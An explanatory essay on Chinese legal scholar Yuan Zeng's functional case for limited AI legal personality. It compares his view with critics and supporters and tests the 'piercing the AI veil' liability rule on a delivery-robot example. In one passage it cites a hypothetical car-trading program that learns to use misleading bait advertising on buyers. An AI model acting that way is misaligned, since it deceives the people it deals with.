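# Yuan Zeng's functional argument for limited AI legal personality

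## Yuan Zeng's 2020 article and the debate it joined

Yuan Zeng (袁曾; Yuan is the surname) is a Chinese legal scholar, born in 1988, who argues that the law should give artificial intelligence limited legal personality. Legal personality is the legal capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Humans and companies have it. When Yuan took up the question in 2017, no country had a statute settling whether an AI system could have it too.

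He made the proposal that year in the journal *Oriental Law* (东方法学). He returned to it in *基于功能性视角的人工智能法律人格再审视* ("Revisiting the Legal Personality of AI from the Functional Perspective") (Yuan, 2020). The author's note to the later article gives his fields as civil and commercial law and maritime law. It lists him as a part-time researcher at Sun Yat-sen University's law school and at a marine science laboratory in Zhuhai, and as a postdoctoral researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's law school. His background in private law may be why his abstract opens with compensation and ownership and never mentions consciousness.

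He has since moved to Shanghai University's law school as an associate researcher and now lists his fields as digital law and international law. There he wrote *生成式人工智能治理的法律回应* (Yuan 2024), on the governance of generative AI. In the abstract, he calls such AI a "production tool" with humanlike powers of reasoning and action, and criticizes regulators for focusing too much on algorithms and too little on the duties of the parties responsible for them.

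The 2020 article appeared in the *Journal of Shanghai University (Social Science Edition)*, volume 37, issue 1, pages 16–26. The journal received the manuscript on 11 October 2018 and published it on 15 January 2020, so Yuan first drafted it about a year after the 2017 article. He or the editors changed at least the author's note after submission, since it acknowledges a 2019 grant. Some of the most useful criticism of his position came out in 2019, when the journal already had the manuscript.

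### Subjects, objects and fictions

Lawyers distinguish legal subjects, which hold rights and duties, from legal objects, which those rights and duties concern. A dog is an object. Its owner may sell it, may claim compensation from a stranger who injures it, and must pay if it bites a passer-by. All of these legal relations are between people. Feng Jie (2019), in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思*, a jurisprudential essay on the status of AI, makes the same point with a pet cat. The owner's relation to the cat is physical, and the legal relations are all with other people. Animal protection laws don't change this, just as criminal laws against damaging property don't give rights to the property.

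A newborn child, by contrast, is a subject. She can inherit a house, although a parent or guardian has to sign for it on her behalf. Chinese lawyers therefore distinguish the capacity to hold rights (权利能力), which they equate with legal personality, from the capacity to act (行为能力), which is the ability to make contracts and other binding decisions oneself. The child has only the capacity to hold rights. Shi Guanbin (2019) observes in *人工智能民事主体资格论* that people with no capacity to act are still subjects in legal systems everywhere. Being human has not always been enough for legal personality, since the law of slave societies denied it to slaves even though they had will and reason.

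A company is also a legal subject, though it has no body or mind. It owns premises, sues and pays damages out of its own funds. It can do so by legal fiction (拟制), the technique by which law treats something as what it is not. The company's charter gives certain people the power to act for it, and when one of them signs a contract within that power, the law counts the signature as the company's. Human beings still do everything. Much of the debate over AI is about which part of this arrangement matters more. Supporters of AI personality emphasize that a non-human thing holds rights because people found this useful, while Feng emphasizes how the company acts and notes that a robot has no people serving as its organs, whose decisions could count as its own.

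### Why the question was live in China

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for developing a new generation of AI. Guo Shaofei (2018), in *“电子人”法律主体论*, quotes the plan's instruction to clarify "AI legal subjects and the related rights, duties and responsibilities". The Chinese phrase can mean either that AI is to become a legal subject or only that someone should work out which people and firms are responsible for it. Guo reads it as an invitation to argue for AI as a subject.

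Criminal law writing on AI grew explosively from 2017, according to Liu Yanhong's *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (2019). Liu suspects that the plan's policy signal contributed to this growth, and considers much of the work an academic bubble of arbitrary "AI plus law" pairings and false problems. Universities were also reorganising. Shi records that Southwest University of Political Science and Law founded the country's first school of AI law in 2017.

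Chinese authors could also cite foreign precedents, of uneven quality. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots. It asked for several options to be studied, including "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run", as quoted in the essay *Tool or Colleague?*. Under this option, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", liable to make good the damage they cause. The resolution itself created no electronic persons. On 25 October 2017 Saudi Arabia declared Sophia, a talking robot with 62 simulated facial expressions, to be a citizen. Guo takes this as state practice in favour of AI personality, but it is poor evidence because, as Shi reports, it later emerged that Sophia's developers had planned her apparent intelligence in interviews in advance, as publicity.

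The legal difficulty is clearer in the case of Xiaoice (小冰), a Microsoft chatbot. In May 2017 a publisher released a book of its poems, priced at nearly 50 yuan. Microsoft had already posted Xiaoice's poems on Chinese websites under 27 pen names without readers noticing that the poets were not human. Sun Zhanli (2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析*, a survey of the debate, remarks that Microsoft, the publisher and the public all regarded Xiaoice as the author, but it could not own copyright because it had no legal personality. Yuan's 2020 abstract opens with several problems, including ownership of intellectual property, liability in tort (the law of compensation for harm) and what rights an AI can hold.

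### Denial, affirmation and limited personality

Yuan sorts the existing positions on AI legal personality into denial, affirmation and limited personality. He rejects the first two, arguing that neither meets actual needs, and adopts the third as a compromise.

Feng gives one of the more careful versions of the case against AI legal personality. In Feng's view, an entity should count as a legal subject only if it meets a factual condition and a normative one. The factual condition is that it has a will, meaning that it can grasp that it has rights and duties and can choose or correct its conduct accordingly. The normative condition is that there is good reason to grant it the status. Feng considers robots with "strong" AI, defined as systems that draw their own rules out of data, which is a much lower bar than the human-level intelligence the term usually implies. Feng grants that such a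 robot may know things about itself, pursue goals and change course when someone tells it no, but argues that it still has no idea of "ought". A chimpanzee beaten for taking another's banana learns that it can't do so without being hit, but not whether it should. Feng argues largely by analogy that the same is true of the robot, so someone who rejects the analogy has little reason to accept the factual argument. The normative argument doesn't depend on the analogy. Feng argues that humans end up paying under whatever compensation scheme a legislature picks, so a separate personality for the robot adds nothing.

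The legal scholar Zheng Ge had already made that second point in 2017. In Sun's summary, Zheng holds that the final bearer of responsibility is always a person, so the robot's legal personality is unnecessary. This view doesn't depend on any opinion about machine minds, which makes it awkward for Yuan, who also wants to decide the matter by what is useful in practice.

On the affirmative side, Guo proposes a new kind of legal subject, the "electronic person" (电子人), defined as a device or system, built by electronic means, that shows features of human intelligence and has autonomy. Guo rejects "robot" because it would exclude software without a body and include machines without intelligence, and "artificial person" because it would also describe a company. Cash machines and automated share-trading systems fall outside the category because they only follow steps that people fixed in advance.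 Guo sets superintelligence aside as too remote.

Guo argues from practice (the precedents above), from history, in which the range of legal subjects has repeatedly changed, and from doctrine. The doctrinal claim is the boldest. Guo holds that existing legal subjects rest on elements of being, capacity and morality, and that electronic persons possess all of them. Here Guo and Feng both ask what the machine is, but they give opposite answers.

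Five months before Yuan submitted his manuscript, the same Shanghai journal had published a different compromise, *论机器人的法律人格* (2018), on the legal personality of robots. According to its abstract, theories that treat AI as an object, through product liability or an analogy with animals, cannot keep up with the technology, while theories that treat it as a subject ignore the fact that present AI is still weak. The paper proposes keeping AI as an object in principle and recognising it as a subject, by legal fiction, in specific circumstances. Its reasoning is close to Yuan's, since both reject the two extremes as unsuited to present conditions. But it treats AI as an object by default, whereas Yuan starts from a person with restricted rights, duties and liability.

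Feng does not consider limited personality a third position between affirmation and denial. On this view, whether something can hold rights is a question of kind, and how many it holds is a question of amount that arises only if it can hold any. A company cannot go to prison, so its liability is narrower than a human being's, but it is still a legal subject. Feng therefore lists Yuan's 2017 article under affirmation. Guo places it among the theories of AI as a subject, and Shi also counts Yuan with the affirmers, adding that they generally agree AI could have only a limited personality. Later work keeps the three-way division but draws its boundaries differently. Wang Chunmei and Wang Jingjing (2022), in *人工智能体私法人格制度构设*, keep a middle route between affirmation and denial and put the electronic person in it, although Guo had offered that idea as an outright affirmation.

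Feng seems to be right about the logic. Given the definition of legal personality, anything that holds even one right in its own name is a legal subject. Yuan's compromise would therefore make AI a legal subject, and it differs from other proposals to do so in how much legal personality it grants.

### The 2017 thesis

Yuan's 2017 article, "A Review of the Limited Legal Personality of AI" (人工智能有限法律人格审视, *Oriental Law* 2017, no. 5), became a standard citation in this literature. Sun gives the fullest summary. Yuan held that AI has an independent and autonomous capacity to act, so it qualifies to hold rights and bear duties and should have legal personality. This personality would be limited because AI can bear the consequences of its conduct only to a limited extent, so special rules, including a special system of tort liability, would have to apply to it. Yuan also called for clear principles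 of attribution, compulsory liability insurance, human-centred supervision and faster work on an AI development act, with the stated aim of keeping AI's development within a controllable range.

Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei (2018), in *论人工智能的拟制法律人格*, quote a line from the article that lists the basic attributes of a legal subject: holding rights, bearing duties, and having the capacity both to act by declaring one's intentions and to bear liability. If Yuan measured AI against that list, the word "limited" probably refers to the last item, because an AI can do things that nobody specifically told it to do but has no money of its own to pay for them.

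On this reading, the 2017 argument depends on a claim about what AI can do, which supports it only weakly. A newborn has no capacity to act but is still a legal subject, so that capacity cannot be necessary for personality. It is hard to see why it should be sufficient either. Feng accepts that robots in some sense act on a "will" of their own, but still denies them personality. To get from "this system acts autonomously" to "this system should hold rights", Yuan needed a further premise about why the law gives anyone personality.

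Yang and Zhang also want AI to have legal personality, for much the same reasons as Zeng, but they think "limited" is the wrong word because it suggests a human or corporate personality with parts removed. They prefer a separate personality, created by fiction and ranking below those of humans and companies. (In a 2017 conference paper they had called it "inferior" personality.) The two proposals are close in content, since Yang and Zhang also allow AI only partial capacities for rights, action and liability. The dispute is over which model to start from. This has some practical effect, because starting from a new category rather than the human case means having to justify each right granted to AI instead of each right withheld.

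This account of Yuan's 2020 argument relies on his own abstract, and the account of the 2017 thesis relies on scholars who cite it. In the 2020 article, Yuan concludes that lawmakers should recognise a limited legal personality for AI, because the law has always conferred personality as a functional arrangement to meet practical needs. His first rule for liability is then "piercing the AI veil" (穿透人工智能面纱), which means looking through the AI's personality to those behind it.

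## The functional test of legal personality

People who disagree about AI personality often disagree about which test to use. Under an ontological test, an entity qualifies as a legal person because of what it is, for instance because it has will, reason or consciousness. Under a functional test, it qualifies if making it a legal person would solve a practical legal problem. Yuan put the functional approach in the title of his 2020 article. In 2018, Sun applied an ontological test, under which a robot can have legal personality only if it has "autonomous consciousness" and can express its will. Sun therefore regards early AI as a tool but expects the law to change as robots become more like humans.

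Even a company would fail a test like Sun's, because it has no consciousness, but it easily passes a functional test. Feng, who opposes personality for robots, explains why. Because the company owns its assets, its creditors have a claim on them ahead of the shareholders' personal creditors. Shareholders can't pull their money out when the business runs into trouble, which makes the company's promises credible to outsiders. Shareholders also normally lose no more than they invested.

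A slave in ancient Rome had will and reason, and so would pass most ontological tests, but Roman law made him property. Masters wanted slaves who could do business for them, and the law allowed this without making slaves persons. A master could let a slave manage and trade with a fund called the *peculium*, which Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, quotes the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo as describing as a "proto-limited liability company". This case is uncomfortable for the functional test, because a Roman lawyer who considered only the masters' needs would have found no practical problem left for personality to solve.

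Whether chimpanzees qualify for personality on an ontological test depends on which property the test uses. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, argued in New York that chimpanzees' autonomy and self-awareness entitled them to habeas corpus, the court order that frees a person from unlawful detention. Feng would deny them personality because they have no idea of "ought". The courts rejected the claim because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, though Chesterman reports critics' reply that infants and people in a coma can't either. A functionalist would ask what personality would add to the existing laws against cruelty. It might let someone sue on the animal's behalf, but a legislature could arrange that in other ways.

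The AI case is less clear. Novelli (2023), in *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context*, imagines a program that trades in used cars and learns on its own that bait advertising, or luring buyers with misleading offers, is profitable. Unless the program is conscious, it fails Sun's test. On a functional test, the answer depends on the rest of the law. If cheated buyers can already sue the program's owner and get their money back, making the program a legal person gains them nothing. But if they lose because the owner can show that nobody chose the tactic or could have foreseen it, there may be a case for personhood.

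### Yuan's argument in four steps

In logical order, the argument in Yuan's abstract goes as follows:

1. The history of legal personality, and of the company in particular, shows that the law grants personality as a functional arrangement to meet practical needs.
2. The widespread use of AI raises such needs in tort liability, capacity for rights and intellectual property.
3. Neither fully denying AI legal personality nor fully affirming it meets these needs.
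4. Lawmakers should therefore recognise a limited legal personality for AI.

The English abstract mistranslates the first step. The Chinese refers to the formation of the 拟制法人, a legal person created by fiction, such as a company, but the English has "the proposed AI legal personality". Anyone reading only the English would miss the precedent on which the argument depends. The article's keywords include "legal engineering" (法律工程), which fits Yuan's view of personality as something lawmakers design for a purpose.

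Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, observed that advocates of AI personality typically argue from its usefulness and compare AI with companies. This approach is attractive partly because it does not require anyone to find out whether an AI has a mind. For Novelli, a person in law is only a "point of imputation", something to which rights, duties and liabilities can attach. Lawmakers can create one for reasons unrelated to the AI's own interests, such as spreading the cost of accidents. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, separates moral status, which concerns what we owe to an entity, from legal agency, which concerns how we organise responsibility. Animals may have moral status without legal agency, and companies have legal agency without moral status. A legislature could therefore give an AI legal agency while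 remaining undecided about whether it is conscious.

Facts about the machine still matter on this approach, but engineers and insurers can investigate them. Novelli would leave a robotic arm on a tractor as a mere thing, and would treat even a highly autonomous robot as a tool if it can't do much damage. The classification depends on how far a system can depart from what its makers foresaw, and how much harm follows when it does. In 2017 Yuan had based his case on AI's capacity to act, but on the functional approach that capacity matters only to the extent that it creates legal problems.

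### What the history can prove

Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, describes history that supports the first step. Roman law let towns, guilds and religious bodies hold property and owe debts as single units, because their obligations continued as members came and went. In the nineteenth century, legislators and judges developed the company into a separate person because large ventures needed capital from investors who would not risk everything they owned. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with appointed guardians to represent it. Baeyaert concludes that lawmakers extended personality to serve governance, without supposing that the new persons were conscious or moral agents.

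Feng accepts much of this but still rejects AI personality, because an entity must have an actual capacity of will before anyone asks whether there is good reason to make it a person. A company meets the first condition only because its officers supply the will, so Feng does not treat it as a precedent for a legal person without a will. The law can connect a robot to humans only by holding them responsible for what it does.

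Functionalists ought to take Feng's argument for requiring will seriously. Legislators use rights and duties to guide conduct. A duty can guide only someone who understands that it exists and can change course to avoid breaking it, so imposing duties on an entity that can't do this defeats their purpose. The argument is itself functional, though it concerns the function of duties and not of personality as a whole.

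The same reasoning seems to exclude newborn babies. Feng compares a company's officers to the legal representative of a person who lacks the capacity to act, so Feng could answer that the representative's will counts as the baby's. But then a legal person doesn't need a will of its own, and a legislature could appoint a human representative for an AI. The Whanganui River raises the same difficulty. It isn't a group of people and has no will, yet it is a legal person because guardians act for it. Feng could reply that the AI, unlike the river, does things that no guardian decided. That seems right and is a good reason to worry about control, but it doesn't show that an AI can't be a legal person. According to Baeyaert, a guardian for a river often makes it easier to hold someone to account, whereas personality for an AI may make it harder.

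Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025), of Fudan University, object to the whole approach. In *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析*, an essay on whether generative AI can be a subject, they argue that functional arguments fail to address what "subject" and "person" mean. On their account, a subject has self-awareness and acts on its own initiative, and an entity that isn't a subject in philosophy can hardly become one in law. Following Kant, they define a person as an end in itself. They conclude that expressions such as "limited personality" and "instrumental personality" make no sense, because a person cannot have merely instrumental value. They cite Yuan's 2020 article as an example of the instrumental view, although he uses the word "limited" in his abstract.

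Some of this dispute comes from the word 人格, which Chinese writers use both for legal personality and for the personhood that gives human beings their dignity. Yuan's proposal needs only the legal sense. Novelli, writing in English, similarly distinguishes functional personhood, which allocates liabilities, from constitutional personhood, which protects fundamental rights. Li and colleagues accept that legal subjects are constructions, and that legislators can give a company its capacity for rights and take it away. They still object that a company always has humans in it, so an AI cut off from all human involvement would be something new. This objection applies to a fully independent electronic person, but much less to an AI with a human representative. They also describe generative AI as mechanically carrying out human instructions and unable to set its own plans, but this description no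 longer fits AI agents that plan and complete long tasks by themselves.

The first step has another weakness: it moves from why lawmakers granted personality to why they should, which history alone can't establish. Yuan needs the further premise that law ought to serve practical needs. That premise is hardly controversial for companies, and his opponents largely share it. Feng holds that all legal institutions exist for human benefit. The essay *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探*, a Chinese defence of AI as a legal subject by fiction, likewise appeals to human interests in efficiency and order.

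Chesterman separates instrumental reasons for legal personality, which concern convenience, from inherent ones, which concern moral worth, and places the recognition of slaves and women under the inherent ones. Nobody now thinks that a freed slave deserved personality because it made commerce run more smoothly. The law's history therefore supports a functional account of artificial persons but not of persons in general, so the functional test only partly avoids the question of machine minds. A legislature can grant an AI personality on practical grounds without knowing whether it is conscious, but it can't safely refuse on those grounds alone, because if the AI did have a mind, the refusal might repeat Rome's mistake of denying personality to slaves.

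A survey of how legal personality expanded also makes the history look tidier than it was, because it leaves out cases where lawmakers met a need in some other way, such as the *peculium* and the trust. A trustee holds and manages property for someone else's benefit, often for generations, but lawyers don't usually regard the trust itself as a person. Baeyaert describes how American companies went on to claim constitutional protections, including free speech, that had little to do with the business needs their personality was meant to serve. Anyone proposing a new legal person on functional grounds should expect its owners to claim rights beyond its original purpose too.

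### Whether AI creates the need

One of the three needs Yuan lists, determining AI's capacity for rights, merely restates the question, because deciding whether AI has that capacity means deciding whether it has legal personality. He may have had contracts in mind, since "smart contracts" (智能合约) is another of the article's keywords. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law for the American states, dealt with much of the contract problem. It covers transactions by "electronic agents", programs that act without a human reviewing each step, and, as Sun points out, it does not count them as persons. Chesterman says that the law treats such a program's error as its user's, much as a slip of the pen binds the writer.

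Intellectual property is a weaker case for AI personality than it first appears. Shi regards a program as a tool and would treat the human who creates with it as the author. Liu argues that there is nothing to own, because a machine that combines words by algorithm has no thought or feeling to express and so produces no "work" under copyright law. Sun thinks that AI might become a copyright holder before it gains any wider personality, but that the benefit would in effect go to the public domain. Liu's refusal of copyright would have roughly the same result. Brensing cites the DABUS cases, in which authorities in Australia, Britain, the United States, the EU and Switzerland refused to recognise an AI system as an inventor. These refusals confirm that an AI can't be an inventor under current law, but they don't show that anyone is worse off as a result.

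Liability for harm is the most serious of the three, and here the weak point is Yuan's third step. Someone who denies AI personality can still change the law on product defects or insurance, and the step fails if one of those changes would solve the problem. Shi's example is a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. Under one proposal, the driver is liable for a crash if the car asks and the driver ignores it. If the car fails to ask, the manufacturer is liable under the ordinary Chinese rule on defective products. Other scholars objected that this would discourage manufacturers or leave some victims without compensation, and proposed compulsory insurance. As of 2019, Shi knew of no scholar who had proposed making the car a legal person to solve the problem.

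Shi's essay rejects nearly every objection of principle to AI legal personality. To the complaint that machine persons would demean human beings, Shi answers that companies have long been legal persons and are still tools for making money. Shi nevertheless concludes that AI personality is not urgent while existing law can cope, and applies a functional test in which the choice depends on what serves human interests better.

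If Liu is right about false problems, much of the scholarship never identified a real need. Writers on AI crime often began with the robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015. By Liu's account, it was ordinary automated machinery and the death was an industrial accident. Others presented theft from cash machines as a problem of the AI age, although China's first cash machine dates from 1987. Liu also lists complications that a new legal person would bring, such as whether a developer would need the AI's consent to edit its code and whether the AI could sue its owner for taking credit for its work. Supporters of personality have to weigh these complications against its benefits, and the three needs in Yuan's abstract are all reasons in favour of it. Liu's examples show that scholars blamed AI for things that simple machines did, but they don't settle the question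 for a system that learns harmful behaviour after its release.

Novelli builds the functional case on that situation, in which a system had no defect when it went on sale and its user handled it properly, but it caused harm through something it had learned. A court may find no careless person to blame. It could make the producer pay regardless of fault, but Novelli worries that this would discourage innovation if applied to every AI product. Personality is then attractive if it distributes the costs better than these alternatives do. Yuan's third step lacks this comparison, at least as he states it in the abstract. The comparison makes the conclusion depend on evidence, including how often such accidents happen, which legal history can't establish. Novelli concedes that if they are rare, an ordinary scheme of liability without fault might be enough.

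The two most recent assessments reach different conclusions. Chesterman holds that most legal systems could make AI a legal person but none has to, and that all should refrain for now. He finds the instrumental reasons insufficient because a manufacturer could argue that the machine, which may own nothing, is the proper defendant. He finds the inherent reasons insufficient because no AI has yet shown evidence of consciousness. But he accepts that legislatures could create a new kind of legal person if AI systems became so independent that no human or company could be held liable for what they do.

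Brensing, an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, thinks lawmakers should prepare for that situation now. He argues that as humans lose real control over AI, holding developers or owners responsible becomes a formality, since they no longer make the decisions. He therefore defends limited personhood on functional grounds and claims to take no position on consciousness. But his case isn't purely functional, because part of his reason for acting early is that AI systems might turn out to have experiences or interests, in which case he thinks people should deal with them on fair terms.

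Yuan's proposal is more modest than the word "personhood" suggests. An AI would operate through a company with a fixed purpose, owned by a holding company under human control. Chesterman, who opposes AI personality, also allows that lawmakers could set up corporate structures for AI systems if they need to, provided that any limit on liability is transparent. He and Yuan therefore disagree less about institutions than about principle. Brensing reports that a pilot using EU limited companies is under development. If it succeeds, it will be evidence that an AI can do business through an existing form of legal person, which would weaken the functional case for the new one Yuan wants.

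## Limited personality and who pays for harm

Yuan recommended a limited legal personality for AI in both 2017 and 2020, but his stated reasons differed. According to Sun, Yuan argued in the 2017 article from AI's autonomous capacity to act. In the 2020 abstract, he argues from practical needs and doesn't mention that capacity. He may have used both arguments in both articles, since summaries and abstracts leave out much of an argument.

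Yuan's apparent move to the middle comes from combining two people's labels: Feng counts the 2017 article as affirmation, while Yuan himself calls his 2020 proposal a compromise. Feng defines affirmation as the view that AI should have a legal personality with clear limits, so the 2020 proposal fits that category too. Feng's middle category contains a different idea, from the scholar Yi Jiming: AI thinks too well to count as a thing, yet it remains a tool that serves people, so it is neither thing nor person. Other writers accept Yuan's label. In *生成式人工智能视域下的人权*, an article on ChatGPT and human rights, Fu Shuju (2023) lists limited personality as a separate view beside AI as a tool and AI as an independent subject.

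Yuan may have added the rule of piercing the AI veil after 2017. He named it as a leading principle in 2020. In 2017, according to Sun, he asked for clear principles of attribution, special tort rules and compulsory insurance. Feng and Shi both cite the 2017 article without mentioning such a rule, but neither discusses its liability rules in detail.

### What "limited" can mean

Feng objects that a subject with few rights is still a subject, so "limited" personality is not a third position. The same objection applies to the "quasi-personality" and "threshold status" that some Western writers had suggested for robots.

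Yuan can accept the objection and lose very little. He could say that AI should have the status a company already has, that of a legal subject with few rights and a restricted kind of liability. He would only have to stop claiming a position between the two camps. Since supporters of AI personality generally wanted a limited form anyway, few people seem to have held the stronger view that his compromise rejects.

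Yuan's abstract does not list the rights that an AI with limited personality would have. A legislature would have to decide whether an AI can own money, whether it can sue, and whether its owner may sell it or switch it off. Shi sketches one answer, in which the robot would be both a subject and an object. It would hold a restricted set of rights, and people would keep full ownership of it. Companies come close to this, since they own property and are themselves owned by shareholders, but a shareholder may not suspend a healthy company at will. Yuan does propose a rule for liability, the limit with the most money at stake.

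### From the corporate veil to the AI veil

Shareholders normally risk only what they invested, so the creditors of a failed company can't take a shareholder's flat. Lawyers call this protection the corporate veil. Courts sometimes pierce it and make shareholders pay the company's debts. China's Company Law provides for this where shareholders abuse the company's separate status to escape debts and seriously harm its creditors. Typically, such a shareholder pays private bills from the company's account and then tells creditors that the account is empty. Feng mentions piercing as a special rule and thinks such exceptions leave the general separation of company and shareholder intact.

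The law is stricter when a company has a single shareholder. That shareholder has to prove that the company's property was separate from their own, and owes the company's debts if they can't. Most robots would resemble this kind of company, since one person or firm usually controls each one.

Piercing the corporate veil is an exception in company law, but Yuan makes "piercing the AI veil" the primary principle (首要归责原则) for assigning liability. A court would begin by looking through the AI to the people and firms behind it, without first having to find any abuse. The journal's English abstract almost completely obscures this by describing the principle as a doctrine that can "unveil the mysteries of AI liability", which sounds like a plea for more transparent algorithms. An English reader would miss both the comparison with company law and Yuan's view that people should pay for the harm.

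The parties behind a robot may include its manufacturer, its software developer, its owner and whoever was operating it at the time. Yuan's abstract doesn't specify which of them pays for harm, or whether they pay even if they did nothing wrong. "Primary" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the people behind an AI always pay for the harm it does, or that a court looks for a responsible person first and the AI itself bears the loss if there isn't one. The AI's legal personality would matter much more on the second reading.

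### A delivery robot with too little cover

The following example does not come from Yuan. A delivery robot knocks down a cyclist, whose losses come to 1,000,000 yuan. The robot has 300,000 yuan of liability cover. The delivery firm that owns and runs it could afford the rest.

| How the law treats the robot | Insurer pays | Firm pays | Cyclist's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a product, with the firm liable | 300,000 | 700,000 | 0 |
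| As a person whose liability stops at its cover | 300,000 | 0 | 700,000 |
| As a person whose veil the court pierces first | 300,000 | 700,000 | 0 |

If the robot is a person with capped liability, the cyclist in effect subsidises the delivery firm. Feng makes the same complaint about pets in a footnote. Suppose a dog owner sets aside money, calls it the dog's own property, and tells a bitten passer-by that compensation is limited to that money because the dog is independently liable. Feng considers this a way for the owner to avoid paying part of the compensation.

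The cap also weakens the firm's reasons to be careful. Say the robot has a one in ten chance of causing this accident during its working life, and a 50,000 yuan sensor would prevent it. The expected harm is 100,000 yuan, so the sensor is worth buying. A firm that bears the whole loss, directly or through its premiums, will buy it. With liability capped at 300,000 yuan, the expected payout is 30,000 yuan. Even if the insurer passed on the entire saving as a lower premium, the firm would lose 20,000 yuan by buying the sensor.

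The table assumes that the firm is liable, so it doesn't show a weakness of treating the robot as a product. If the robot learned the harmful behaviour after its sale, as in the situation Novelli describes, the cyclist may be unable to prove a defect or carelessness. The insurer would then owe nothing, because ordinary liability insurance covers only what the policyholder owes, and the cyclist would bear the full million.

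The American lawyer John Frank Weaver proposes AI personality for this gap. In *人工智能机器人的法律责任* (2019), a Chinese translation of part of his book on robots and the law, Weaver distinguishes AI that mainly saves people trouble from AI that mainly improves their work, such as a surgical system. People have a duty to supervise only the second kind. If no supervisor was at fault, no one else who dealt with the AI caused the harm, and the product had no defect, Weaver would make the AI a legal person and have it pay out of insurance or a reserve fund. The delivery robot saves people trouble, so nobody had to supervise it. The cyclist would get 300,000 yuan, where the ordinary rules might give nothing. Weaver adds that this would encourage manufacturers to innovate. It would probably lead them to build more robots, but the sensor example suggests it would not encourage them to build safer ones.

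Yuan's rule gives the cyclist the same million as a successful product claim. It would be better for the cyclist than that claim if piercing made the firm pay without proof of a defect or fault, but the advantage would then come from strict liability. A legislature can make the firm strictly liable in one sentence, as Chinese law already does for most people who keep animals, without declaring the robot a person and then telling courts to disregard its personhood.

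### What personality adds once the veil is gone

A legal person can make sense even if it doesn't shield its owners. Yang and Zhang note that Chinese law recognises unincorporated organisations as civil subjects, alongside human beings and legal persons such as companies. A partnership is an unincorporated organisation. It can sign a lease and go to court in its own name, but if its money runs out, the partners normally pay the rest of its debts. Partnerships are still useful because several people want to do business under one name. Yuan could say that his AI is a subject of this sort, which seems a better comparison for him than the company. But a robot with its veil pierced would need some comparable use for its name.

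Contracts are the most obvious place where limited personality might be useful, since the robot might pay for its own charging or for the use of a lift. But if the charging company can always claim against the delivery firm, it is in the same position as if the robot were treated as the firm's tool. Treating the robot as a separate party might help if robots changed hands often, because a creditor could then claim against the robot without working out who had owned it at the time. Maritime law, one of Yuan's fields, already does something similar. Certain claims attach to a ship and follow it to a new owner, and in China this does not require the ship to be a legal person.

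Yang and Zhang think an AI system must have legal personality before the law can settle who owns what it produces and who is liable for the harm it does. They also want a public register of AI systems, modelled on company registration. A register would help the cyclist find the delivery firm, but it wouldn't require the AI system to be a legal person, just as number plates help people trace a car's owner without the car being one.

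In Chinese copyright practice, by contrast, the mainstream view treats AI as a tool with which people create works, and courts have adopted this view, according to Cong Lixian and Li Yonglin (2023) in *生成式 AI的作品认定与版权归属*. Jiang and Wu, in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, discuss a Chinese suit over AI output that infringed earlier works. They describe the judgment as the first anywhere on whether the provider of a generative AI service should bear copyright liability for such output. They criticise the court for not deciding whether the output could itself be protected by copyright, but the court still ruled on the provider's infringement without making the AI a party.

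If the robot owned copyrights, the cyclist might be able to claim against its royalties too. That would help only if the firm couldn't pay the claim itself and the law had stopped it from taking the royalties out first.

So neither contracts nor intellectual property clearly explains why Yuan needs a new legal person once he has pierced its veil. The better explanation is that sometimes nobody is behind the veil. An anonymous developer might have released the robot's software, and the firm that ran it might have dissolved. *The Responsibility Anchor* (He, 2026) argues that writers on responsibility gaps, on legal personhood, and on funds and insurance all assume that liability can attach to something. This assumption is explicit in the veil metaphor, which places someone behind the veil. When nobody is there, legal personality for the robot gives the cyclist a defendant, but the cyclist is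 compensated only if somebody has set money aside.

### Funds and insurance

Feng argues that a legislature can provide that money without AI personality. It can make owners pay, along with manufacturers for design faults and users for misuse. It can have them set up a compensation fund, which would pay victims up to its limit. Or it can require insurance, as it does for cars, which spreads the cost across society. Feng would also allow insurance and a fund together, with the fund covering harm that the insurance doesn't. In the cyclist's case, the insurer would pay 300,000 yuan and the fund could pay the remaining 700,000.

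The fund matters most for the dispute with Yuan, because Feng accepts that it may release owners and manufacturers from paying anything above its limit, which society might tolerate to help the robot industry grow. A legislature that wants a cap can therefore write one into the fund's rules, which removes what looked like the one distinctive benefit of a robot with capped liability. Feng admits that the fund would itself be a legal person, but it would be an ordinary one with people behind it, and the robot would remain an object. Feng also says that people have to answer for a robot as long as it is an artefact, "unless" it can profit from its own operation. Feng doesn't develop this exception, and it fits awkwardly with the claim elsewhere in the essay that robots can't understand duties at all, since earning money wouldn't give them that understanding.

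Shi builds the same insurance into a scheme of AI personality. Each robot would leave the factory with compulsory cover, which would serve as its initial assets, as registered capital does for a company. The owner would hold the robot's earnings on its behalf. If the robot harmed someone, the victim could draw on those earnings only after the insurance had paid, because Shi wants to protect investors. The owner could then insure the robot again. If insurers refused, the robot would have to stop taking part in civil life, and an owner who let it carry on uninsured would be jointly liable for everything it did.

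Suppose the delivery robot had earned 200,000 yuan. Under Shi's scheme, the cyclist would receive 500,000 yuan and go uncompensated for the other half of the loss. They might well get less, because Shi also lets the owner dispose of the robot's property, apparently at any time. A firm that withdrew the earnings every evening would leave only the insurance to pay the cyclist. Company law restricts how shareholders may withdraw money for this reason, but Shi's sketch has no equivalent rule.

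Shi's scheme stays closer to company law than Yuan's, though Shi doesn't argue for it strongly. Under it, the owner becomes fully liable only for the misconduct of running the robot without insurance. Personality then shifts more of the loss to the cyclist. Yuan protects the cyclist, but his version of personality changes little unless nobody else is responsible for the robot. Anyone defending AI personality on practical grounds has to choose between these versions, and the choice is uncomfortable because personality has its largest effect where it hurts victims.

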